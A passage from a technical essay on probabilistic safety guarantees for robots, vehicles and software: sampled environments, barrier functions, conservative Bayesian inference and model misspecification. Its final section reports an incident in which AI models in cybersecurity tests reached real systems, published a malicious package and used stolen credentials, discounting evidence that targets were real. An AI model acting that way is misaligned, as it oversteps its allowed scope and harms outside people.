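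One approach is to divide the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set. Any method can be used to find a policy from the training set. One option is to learn an interval MDP for each training environment, merge these into a single interval MDP whose intervals are wide enough to cover all of theirs, and compute the policy with the best worst-case performance. Another is to use reinforcement learning to improve the policy in whichever training environment it currently performs worst.

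After the policy is fixed, the method uses recorded runs from each verification environment to learn an interval MDP that contains the true environment with probability at least 0.9999. It then computes the policy's worst-case value in each interval MDP, and the worst of these values is the certified result.

The proof has to allow for interval MDPs that are wrong. With 300 verification environments, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 3%, but the researchers wanted the whole guarantee to fail with a probability of at most 1%. The theorem therefore requires only that most of the interval MDPs are right, and it raises ε as if the engineers had discarded a few of the environments. At 99% confidence, ε was 0.027 with learned intervals, compared with 0.015 if all 300 environments were known exactly.

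The table gives results for four of the six benchmarks. The FireWire network protocol has a larger ε because it had only 150 verification environments. The researchers also tested each policy in 1,000 new environments to estimate the true risk.

| Benchmark | Policy's result in the worst sampled environment | Certified result | ε | New environments with a worse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, chance of success | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.027 | 0.3% |
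| Aircraft avoidance, chance of success | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.027 | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle, chance of success | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.027 | 0.4% |
| FireWire, probability to minimise | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.055 | 0.4% |

The certified results are close to the true ones, which the method has no access to. But they would not be good results for a real drone, because up to 29% of flights may fail to reach the target safely even in the environments that the guarantee covers. This drone model has 4,096 states and 15 parameters, so it is also much smaller than the one with 900 parameters.

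Schnitzer and colleagues also tried discarding the worst sampled environments. For the drone, discarding 5 raised ε to 0.052, and discarding 10 raised it to 0.075. The observed shares of worse results were 2.3% and 5.7%. The bound is therefore closer to the observed share when engineers discard more samples, because the worst of 300 results is so extreme that few new environments fall below it.

The method needs a lot of data. The experiments used up to a million simulated runs per environment, or up to 300 million for the verification set alone. Pooling the data for transitions that share a parameter reduces this number. Engineers can also skip the interval MDPs and estimate the policy's success rate in each environment directly, as long as the estimate comes with a valid lower bound. If the test ends after a fixed time, they don't need to know anything about the transitions to do this.

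### Random disturbances and barrier functions

Sampling can also replace knowledge of a disturbance, such as the wind gusts that push a vehicle off course. In this case, engineers know the equations of motion but not the distribution of the disturbance, and each sample is one gust instead of a whole environment. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, combine such samples with barrier functions. A barrier function B assigns a number to every position, and it is zero or negative outside the safe region. Engineers look for one that satisfies

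B(next position) ≥ γ · B(current position)

for every safe position and every possible disturbance, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If B is positive now, it is then positive after the next step too, so the system never leaves the part of the safe region where B is positive.

Suppose a cart must stay within 1 m of the centre of a lane. At each step, the steering halves its distance x from the centre, and a random push d then moves it sideways, so the next position is 0.5x + d. The function B(x) = 1 − x² satisfies the condition with γ = 0.5 as long as no push exceeds 0.5 m. If a push of 0.8 m is possible, however rare, no barrier function can satisfy the condition, because three such pushes in a row in the same direction take the cart out of the lane from any starting point.

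With the scenario approach, engineers require the condition only for the pushes they have sampled. If B is linear in its m coefficients, the problem is convex, and a sufficient number of samples is

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + m).

This simple formula requires more samples than the binomial tail does. For 15 coefficients, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, it gives 4,382 samples. With confidence 1 − β, a new push then breaks the condition with probability at most ε, whatever the cart's position. Since the pushes are independent, a cart that starts where B is positive stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

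Wu and colleagues tested the method on ten small systems and compared it with a worst-case search over all possible disturbances. The worst-case search found a certified region in three systems and the sampling method in seven. In one system where both succeeded, the worst-case region covered 45% of the safe area. With ε = 0.01, the sampled region covered 65%, and the certified probability of staying safe for five steps was 0.951. Computing the sampled region took almost eight minutes, compared with four seconds for the worst-case search, because every sample adds a constraint.

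In a model of a jet engine, the sampling method found no region it could certify, even with ε = 0.99. The method requires the condition to hold for every sampled disturbance, so rare and extreme samples count as much as ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues therefore offer another method that requires a similar condition only on average over the samples. For the jet engine, its lower bound on the probability of safety was about 0.01 below the bound computed from the true distribution. But this method certifies only one step at a time.

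The bound (1 − ε)ᵏ also becomes weak as the number of steps grows. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.37 after 100 steps and practically zero after 1,000. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) extend the guarantee to unlimited time in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. They prove that a system has some chance of staying safe forever only if the safe region contains an invariant set, a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Otherwise, a series of disturbances will eventually push it out of the safe region. The cart, for example, will leave the lane sooner or later if pushes can reach 0.8 m, but if they can't exceed 0.5 m, the whole lane is an invariant set.

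Their method first finds an invariant set with a worst-case calculation. It then uses samples to certify that the system reaches this set within K steps and stays safe on the way, with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. Once the system is in the set, no disturbance in the assumed range can make it unsafe, so the same bound holds for all time. With ε = 0.01 and K = 5, the bound is again 0.951. But the engineers have to know the full range of possible disturbances in advance, and no finite sample can rule out a stronger disturbance.

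Samples can also help identify states that make a bad outcome more likely whichever policy the system follows. Oura and Ito (2025) look for such states in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*. In a small example with known parameters, the probability of the bad outcome is at most 0.48 from the start, but at least 0.6 once the system has entered either of two states. When the parameters are random, they repeat this analysis in each sampled MDP, count the samples in which a given group of states qualifies, and apply the corrected bound of Badings and colleagues to the count. An engineer could use the result to decide where a robot needs an extra sensor or a barrier.

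### Does the sample represent the deployment?

All these guarantees apply only to new environments from the same distribution as the sample. In the drone study, a manufacturer that sampled weather with all wind directions equally likely would certify with 99.99% confidence that at least 90.6% of days are suitable. If a northward push is in fact twice as likely as the others, at most 83.2% of days are suitable. The calculation would contain no mistake, and more samples from the wrong wind pattern wouldn't reveal the problem.

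Engineers can allow for a limited mismatch between the environments they sample and those in deployment. If no group of environments is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the sampling, the bound fails in at most c × ε of deployment environments. Doubling the probability of some warehouses therefore raises this limit to at most 2ε. There is no such c if the robot will also work in hospitals and the sample contained none.

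The draws also have to be independent. Suppose the manufacturer collects its 1,375 samples by visiting 55 warehouses for 25 hours each. Hours in the same building share a floor and layout, so in the worst case the manufacturer has only 55 independent samples. With β = 10⁻⁶, ε is then 22% instead of 1%. Simulators make independent draws easy, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator's distribution of environments. Similarly, if engineers draw the environments from a posterior, ε is a share of posterior probability and depends on the prior.

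Even with a perfect sample, the guarantee doesn't limit how high the risk can be in the remaining share ε of warehouses. Suppose that in one warehouse out of 10,000, a magnetic crane disables the robot's brakes, and every trip through the shortcut ends in an accident. A sample of 1,375 warehouses has an 87% chance of including none of these. The manufacturer would then report λ = 0.015 and ε = 0.01, and both figures could be correct, because the dangerous warehouses make up only a hundredth of ε. If the order book lists 20,000 warehouses, about two of them have such a crane.

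To cover warehouses this rare with β = 10⁻⁶, the manufacturer would need about 138,000 random draws, so inspecting all 20,000 warehouses would be less work. If engineers think of the crane, they can instead add a warehouse with one to the check by hand. They then need a model of how the crane affects the brakes, but no estimate of how common such cranes are.

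## How does model uncertainty enter the stated probability of harm?

The λ that a verifier reports is the probability of harm only in the cases its guarantee covers. Someone deciding whether to switch the robot on needs the total probability of harm, which engineers calculate using the law of total probability. They divide everything that could happen into separate cases, multiply the probability of each case by the probability of harm in that case, and add the results.

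A guarantee based on a sample of warehouses has four cases. Suppose the verifier proves λ = 10⁻⁴ from 1,375 warehouses, and the engineers judge that η is 10⁻³. The sample size gives ε = 10⁻² and β = 10⁻⁶.

| Case | Probability of the case | Highest harm probability in it | Contribution | Total if this contribution were ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true environment is outside the set | η | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0102 |
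| It is inside, but the sample was misleading | at most β | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0111 |
| The sample was sound, but the bound fails in this warehouse | at most ε | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0021 |
| The bound holds in this warehouse | at most 1 | λ | 0.0001 | 0.0110 |

Adding the contributions gives

P(harm) ≤ λ + ε + β + η,

which is 0.0111 here, or about 10⁻². A proof with a λ ten times lower would barely change the total. A sample ten times larger would cut it by four fifths, if λ stayed the same. The manufacturer's earlier claim has a similar weakness. Its λ of 0.015 was below the limit of 0.02, but with ε = 0.01 the total is 0.025.

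Some guarantees don't need all four terms. If engineers assume an uncertainty set without using data or sampling, ε and β are not needed and the bound is λ + η.

The bound assumes that harm is certain whenever the guarantee fails, but engineers can often justify a lower probability. If a speed limiter keeps the probability of harm below 0.1 even in warehouses where the guarantee fails, the ε term shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001. Strigini (2025) calls such arguments "backup claims" and notes that safety analyses often already contain the material for them. In his example, a system's mishap probability has a 90% chance of being 10⁻⁷ and a 10% chance of being 10⁻², which averages to about 10⁻³. A backup claim that lowers the probability in the bad case to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the average to about 10⁻⁵.

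### Which terms can engineers add?

Once the sample is fixed, λ and ε both describe the next crossing, where the warehouse is chosen at random and what happens in it is also random. Engineers can add the two terms as long as the warehouse comes from the distribution they sampled.

β describes the sampling, which is over by the time anyone reads the report. Before sampling, engineers can include β in a statement about the whole procedure, such as the probability that it will approve the robot and that the first crossing will then hurt someone. Afterwards, β may understate the doubt about the result in hand. In the brake workshop described earlier, for example, β was 0.05, but a brake that passed every test had a 15% chance of being bad.

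Engineers should therefore normally report β separately as a confidence level, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. They can add it to the stated probability of harm after the fact if it is a posterior probability based on a prior they accept.

The distinction matters less when β is very small. If a company tests many products with β = 10⁻⁶ and approves at least one in 100, at most about one approval in 10,000 is based on a misleading sample.

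η is a judgement, and no sample determines it. Engineers who are willing to give it a number can add it. Those who regard the doubt as Knightian have to state it as a condition, for example "provided that one of our models is right".

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to scientific reports about catastrophes. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

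P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A report can only estimate P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X given that the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but a reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

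The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher.

Their main examples come from particle physics. One safety analysis for the RHIC collider in the United States put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 10⁻⁴ chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap after the collider had run for five years. The analysis had used the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but any living observer would see that survival however dangerous the universe was. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below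 10⁻¹² per year, so this flaw did not mean the collider was dangerous. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a co-author of the main black-hole safety study for the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimate that low is almost useless as a measure of the real risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger.

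In general, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues accept this objection, but note that when the reported probability is almost zero, nearly any alternative is higher. They also argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, in reply to the objection that it never goes away because every argument might be flawed. The black-hole study used three arguments in sequence, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail.

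They also divide possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. A computer-checked proof mainly protects against errors of calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For proofs about software, the rate of error is unknown. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects evidence on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

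Safety arguments for advanced AI systems face the same difficulty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which must hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. The remaining 5% doubt is 500 times the λ in the warehouse example. Barrett and colleagues note that other structures, such as several different arguments for one claim, might do better.

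### Accidents with a shared cause

A wrong model is wrong on every trip. This matters whenever engineers combine several events, such as the crossings that one robot makes in a month. For the warehouse shortcut, the posterior average was 0.0038 per crossing. If each crossing were an independent event with that probability, the chance of at least one accident in 100 crossings would be

1 − (1 − 0.0038)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.317.

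But the same model applies to all 100 crossings, so the verifier has to do the calculation within each model first and then average.

| Model | Posterior weight | At least one accident in 100 crossings | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.634 | 0.057 |
| C | 0.01 | nearly 1 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | 0.153 |

The correct figure is less than half of the other, but the expected number of accidents is 0.38 in both calculations. In the correct one, the accidents are concentrated in fewer cases. If nobody stops the robot, there is about a 1% chance that model C is true and the robot has ten or more accidents. If the crossings were independent, the chance of ten or more would be below one in 100 billion.

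Independence has the opposite effect on redundant safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that if two components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.001, 0.01 or 0.2, depending on whether model A, B or C is true, and are independent within each model. The probability that both fail is

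0.90 × 0.001² + 0.09 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁴.

Squaring the average failure rate of 0.0038 gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, but the true joint failure rate is about 28 times higher. The difference between the two figures is the variance of the failure rate across the models. A third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the joint failure rate by a factor of five, compared with a factor of 263 if the failures were independent.

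Separate designs don't fully solve this problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

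Shared causes also change how the combined bound grows with use. ε, β and η concern the environment and the data, so if a robot stays in one warehouse, each counts once however often it crosses the aisle. Only λ accumulates. With the figures from the start of this section, the bound for 100 crossings is about 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.021, rather than 100 × 0.0111, which would exceed 1. A better proof therefore lowers the bound only slightly for a single crossing but becomes worthwhile for a robot that will make thousands.

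### Conservative Bayesian inference

These calculations used exact posterior weights, which engineers can seldom defend. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a few facts about the prior and then uses the worst prior that fits them. The cautious prior in the earlier software-testing example works the same way. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed CBI for safety-critical software.

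The simplest version needs one fact: an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. In the worst prior, the failure probability is exactly y with probability 1 − x, and failure is certain with probability x. As Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show, the probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x) · y + x = x + y − xy.

This is nearly λ + η, if y is the proved bound and x is the doubt about it. To justify a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³ from a stricter claim of 10⁻⁴, the expert must be 99.91% confident in the stricter claim.

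Something like this happened with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Experts could not agree that the evidence for its protection software supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ after a review found that this was enough for the plant as a whole. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that some people seemed to treat 10⁻³ as certain because they were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴. The formula shows how much confidence that step needs. Later tests supported 10⁻³.

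Failure-free operation makes the bound much more useful. After even one success, failure can't be certain, so the worst prior has to move the doubt x to a lower failure rate. After n successes, the worst choice is roughly 1/n above y, a rate that often survives that many tests. For small x, the resulting bound is roughly

y + x / (2.7 · n).

The table gives exact values from Bishop and colleagues for y = 0.0005.

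| Demands without failure | 90% confident in y | 99% confident in y | 99% confident in y, including 90% that there are no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00040 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 | 0.00008 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 |

The middle columns never fall below 0.0005, because the expert has given no reason to believe in any lower rate. The last column can fall further because the expert also thinks the system may be perfect. Bishop and colleagues find such a belief plausible for a very simple program with some formal verification. The belief also helps with long-term predictions. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) splits the chance of surviving n demands into a constant part for fault-free software and an exponentially decaying part for faulty software. If the software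 has a 90% chance of being fault-free, its chance of surviving any number of demands is at least 90%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied CBI to self-driving cars. An earlier RAND Corporation study used classical statistics and a human fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The study found that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Strigini (2021) converts this to 100 cars driving continuously for 12.5 years at 25 miles per hour.

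Suppose the makers are already 90% confident, from design and simulation, that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The worst-case prior puts the other 10% of the probability on a fatality rate just above the human one. The odds of safety start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving n miles without a fatality multiplies the odds by about e^(n × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸), so the car needs 69 million fatality-free miles. With only 10% initial confidence, it needs 476 million, well above the classical figure.

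Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires far more miles when there are fatal accidents. In one example with 43 fatal accidents, the classical method needed about 5 billion miles to support a fatal accident rate 20% below the human rate, while CBI with 90% initial confidence needed 79 billion.

CBI can also transfer evidence between environments. If the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city and the makers are certain that a second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing there. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, 170 million. The last figure is higher than 69 million because the makers' strong initial belief concerned only the first city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence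 that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.

The worst prior depends on the question, which makes CBI easy to misuse. Suppose an expert is 99% confident in y = 0.0005 and sees 100 successes. The prior that maximises the average failure rate puts the other 1% of probability at a rate of about 0.01. If the expert reuses that prior to ask whether the rate is above 0.001, the probability appears to be 0.37%. The worst prior for this second question puts the 1% just above 0.001, where the 100 successes reduce it less, and the probability is 0.95%. Zhao and colleagues warn that such mistakes always make a system look safer than the evidence justifies.

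Coarse data can also mislead. A monitor in a self-driving car can brake for no reason or fail to brake in an emergency, but some logs record only that it made an error, not which kind. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use the data cautiously.

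### What testing can show about very rare failures

CBI relies on beliefs from before the test because testing alone reveals little about very rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini made this case in 1993, when civil aircraft had a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They considered a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate and an observer who starts out knowing nothing about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another t hours is

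t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has even odds of lasting another 1,000, and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Even odds of lasting another 10⁹ hours would require a test of the same length, or about 114,000 years.

Strong prior beliefs can reduce the amount of testing needed, but they need their own evidence. In another example from the paper, an observer wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to hold that belief before testing starts. A good record with earlier products provides only limited support. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and the observer knew nothing about it before those projects, the chance that it fails on the next one is still 1 in 12.

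Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept this but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment recognises every failure. They also deny that they set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

Another response is to accept some uncertainty and limit its consequences. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing a new system in stages, so that safe operation on a small scale supports the case for operating on a larger scale. A company could start using the shortcut in a few warehouses and expand if nothing goes wrong.

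### Wording for a safety report

A safety report should give every term, along with the number of crossings it covers and the origin of each figure. For the example at the start of this section, the engineers could write:

> "We put the probability of an injury at no more than 0.021 over 100 crossings in one warehouse drawn at random from our order book. That figure includes 0.01 for warehouses where our proved limit of 0.0001 per crossing holds, 0.01 for warehouses where it may fail, and 0.001 for the chance, by our own estimate, that none of our models is right. The first two figures rest on a random sample of 1,375 warehouses and a method that gives a misleading result at most once in a million samples."

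## What happens to the guarantee if no model in the set is right?

In the earlier junction example, a robot that counted 15 people before choosing an aisle had a harm probability of 0.009, whichever of the two aisles was crowded. Suppose instead that both aisles are crowded and people come out of each equally often. The robot then hits someone with probability 0.1 whichever aisle it enters, about eleven times the certified figure. The calculation was correct for the two environments it covered, but it did not cover one where both aisles are crowded.

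Each rule relies on some version of realizability.

| Rule | What the guarantee needs | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, credal set | The truth is in the set | No statement about the real probability of harm |
| Posterior average | The prior gives the true model some weight | With enough data, roughly the harm probability under the model that predicts the data best |
| α-set | α is below β times the true model's prior | Nothing, because that prior is zero and no α is small enough |
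| Sample of environments | Deployment draws from the sampled distribution | A weaker bound, if engineers can limit how far the two distributions differ |

The second row comes from a theorem in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006). If the true model is not in the set, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the same result for a finite list of models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses this result to extend part of its argument for independent data, replacing the true model with the nearest ones. The rule that picks the largest product of weight and harm then eventually gives a harm estimate at least as high as the nearest model's, which helps only if that model is right about harm.

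A posterior can also strongly favour one model when its models are equally wrong. At the junction with two crowded aisles, each passer-by doubles the odds of one environment or the other. After 1,000 people, there is about an even chance that the odds favour one of them by more than four million to one, in which case the robot is practically certain that an aisle full of people is empty. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes this kind of false certainty. The posterior may also never settle on one answer. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) cites a 1966 result by Berk that it can alternate forever between models equally near the truth.

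For sampled environments, *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) notes that guarantees are extremely hard to provide without some known connection between the old distribution and the new one. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, assume a limit μ on the Wasserstein distance between the two, the average distance that probability has to move. They estimate a region that should contain a system's future paths, and they require it to hold each sampled path even after a shift of up to R. The share of new paths that leave the region is then at most

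ε + μ/R,

because more than a share μ/R of the paths cannot move further than R without exceeding the average. If ε is 0.01, the paths move by 1 cm on average and R is 20 cm, the bound is 0.06. A larger R lowers it but makes the region wider. Unlike the factor c from earlier, this limit allows for paths that the old distribution never produced, as long as they are close to ones that it did.

### The best predictor can miss the hazard

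Suppose a camera watches the warehouse aisle. The robot always stops for people, but it collides with a forklift if one is in the aisle when it enters. Neither of the engineers' two models is right.

| | Person | Forklift (= harm) | Clear | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0 |
| Model X | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0.89999 | 0.0036 |
| Model Y | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.0367 |

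Model X is ten times nearer to the truth by this measure, although it understates the harm by a factor of 100. Model Y is exactly right about the harm but predicts too many people. In 1,000 typical observations, the camera sees one forklift, which multiplies the odds of Y by 100. The other 999 observations favour X so strongly that odds starting at 1 to 1 end up at about 2 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for X. If the limit on harm is 0.0001, the posterior average permits the crossing. So does the α-set with α = 0.00005 once it drops Y, typically after about 300 observations. More data make the result worse because they remove Y, the only model that would have blocked the robot.

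The divergence weights each error by how often it matters for prediction, so errors about dangerous events, which are usually rare, can count for little. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* warns that using a wrong model can affect the quantities people care about profoundly or not at all. It recommends checking the favoured model directly against the data, whereas Bayesian updating only compares the models on the list with each other. Under model X, the chance of seeing any forklift in 1,000 observations is 1%, and the chance of seeing two or more in 2,000 is about 1 in 5,000. Engineers who made this check would soon doubt X, however poorly Y predicted the data.

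In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) notes that a learned world model may pick up that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but a safety argument requires knowing how the risk changes when visibility gets worse.

The nearest model can also change with the robot's behaviour. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies agents whose actions affect their data. For these agents, the nearest model depends on how often they take each action. If the verifier uses logs from quiet hours to approve crossings at any time, a different model may be nearest once the robot starts crossing at other times.

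### How small errors accumulate

A model may be nearly right at every step and still be a poor guide to a long run. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps under the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε′ at each step. The policy should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

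(1 − ε′)ⁿ.

With ε′ = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 0.37. To keep it at 0.99, ε′ would have to be about 0.00001.

The formula assumes that ε′ limits the chance of an error at each step, whatever happened in earlier steps. If engineers know only the overall chance for each step, the answer depends on how errors at different steps are related.

| Errors at 0.001 per step | Chance that the model is right for all 1,000 steps |
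|---|---|
| One shared cause makes every step wrong or none | 0.999 |
| Errors are independent | 0.37 |
| Every run has exactly one error, at a random step | 0 |

A similar formula applies when the model is always slightly off instead of occasionally wrong. Let d be the largest difference between the model's and reality's probabilities for any event at the next step. Bian and Abate (2017) prove in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* that the probabilities of harm within k steps then differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ. This is slightly tighter than the bound of k × d used earlier for unlisted models. It holds because we can run the model and the real system side by side, matching their random moves as often as possible. They separate at each step with probability at most d, so they are still together after k steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᵏ. The bound can't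 be improved in general, because reality may contain a hazard of probability d per step that the model lacks.

Without a deadline, the effect of a model error depends on how soon the run ends. Suppose accidents are impossible in the model, but the real robot has one with probability 0.001 per step. About 1% of runs end in an accident if the robot leaves the aisle with probability 0.1 per step, but half do if that probability is 0.001. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, show that a known bound on such differences over unlimited time also cannot be tightened.

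These results bound the harm when the model's error is small, but engineers still have to supply the size of that error. Bian and Abate's closeness measure can be computed for two finite models, but nobody has a finite model that exactly describes the real world.

### Enlarging the set on purpose

Engineers who expect their models to be wrong can add room for error before the check. The contamination model assumes that one of the listed models applies with probability 1 − η and that anything at all may happen otherwise. By the formula in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021), the upper probability of harm is then

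(1 − η) · λ + η.

At the junction, η = 0.05 would raise the certified figure from 0.009 to 0.059. This is still below the 0.1 that applies when both aisles are crowded, because it averages over cases where the models are right and cases where they are wrong.

The contamination can also apply at every step, as in the robust MDPs of *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025). The worst case is easy to compute because the adversary assigns all of the free probability to harm. But a policy that is perfectly safe under the original model then has an upper harm probability of 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ after n steps, the complement of Dalrymple and colleagues' formula. *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (2008) gives an example in which repeated contamination eventually destroys all information about the system's state.

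Distance balls add only models that resemble the original. For instance, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) puts a Kullback–Leibler ball around a model of the training environment. A small ball can be enough. An L1 ball of radius 0.002 around model X contains the true model, and its worst member has a harm probability of 0.00101, so the verifier would block the crossing. Choosing the radius is difficult. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) separates the error caused by a wrong model from the error caused by limited samples, and only the second is sure to vanish as samples accumulate.

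The choice of distance also affects whether the set can account for forklifts. If model X gave forklifts a probability of exactly zero, no Kullback–Leibler ball of finite radius around X would include a model in which they can appear, because the divergence of that model from X would be infinite. An L1 ball could include such a model, but only if X already has a state for "forklift in the aisle", since neither kind of ball adds new states.

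Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid a sharp boundary. Their decision makers consider every model outside the set too, but give it less influence the further away it is, so that these models form a "protective belt". Translated to harm, each option's score is the highest value of

h(p) − c · distance(p, U), over all models p,

where U is the uncertainty set and c sets how quickly the influence fades. The score can rank a shortcut against a detour, but it isn't an upper bound on the probability of harm. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) similarly gives fear of misspecification its own parameter, so that a Bayesian's estimate doesn't settle below the true value as data accumulate.

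A third approach lets some parts of the environment behave in any way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for people, and infra-Bayesian hypotheses allow it in general. If a forklift may appear anywhere at any time, λ for the crossing is 1. λ falls only if the engineers can rely on something that holds whatever the driver does, such as a locked gate. If the gate fails once in 10,000 crossings, forklifts add at most 0.0001 to λ.

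| Enlargement | What engineers must know in advance | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination once per run | The chance η that no model applies | Nothing, if η is high enough |
| Contamination at every step | That chance per step, and the number of steps | Nothing, if the chance is high enough |
| Distance ball | A suitable distance and a radius | Anything beyond the radius or without a state in the model |
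| Free components | Which parts are free, and what limits their effects | Parts that nobody thought to include |

### An isolated environment that was online

Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Nobody had issued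 a formal guarantee for these tests, but a verifier whose world models all treated the test machines as isolated would have calculated a worst-case probability of zero for harm to outsiders. Anthropic also found that the Claude models discounted evidence that their targets were real, so the open connection wasn't the only cause. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

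### Does it help to state the assumptions?

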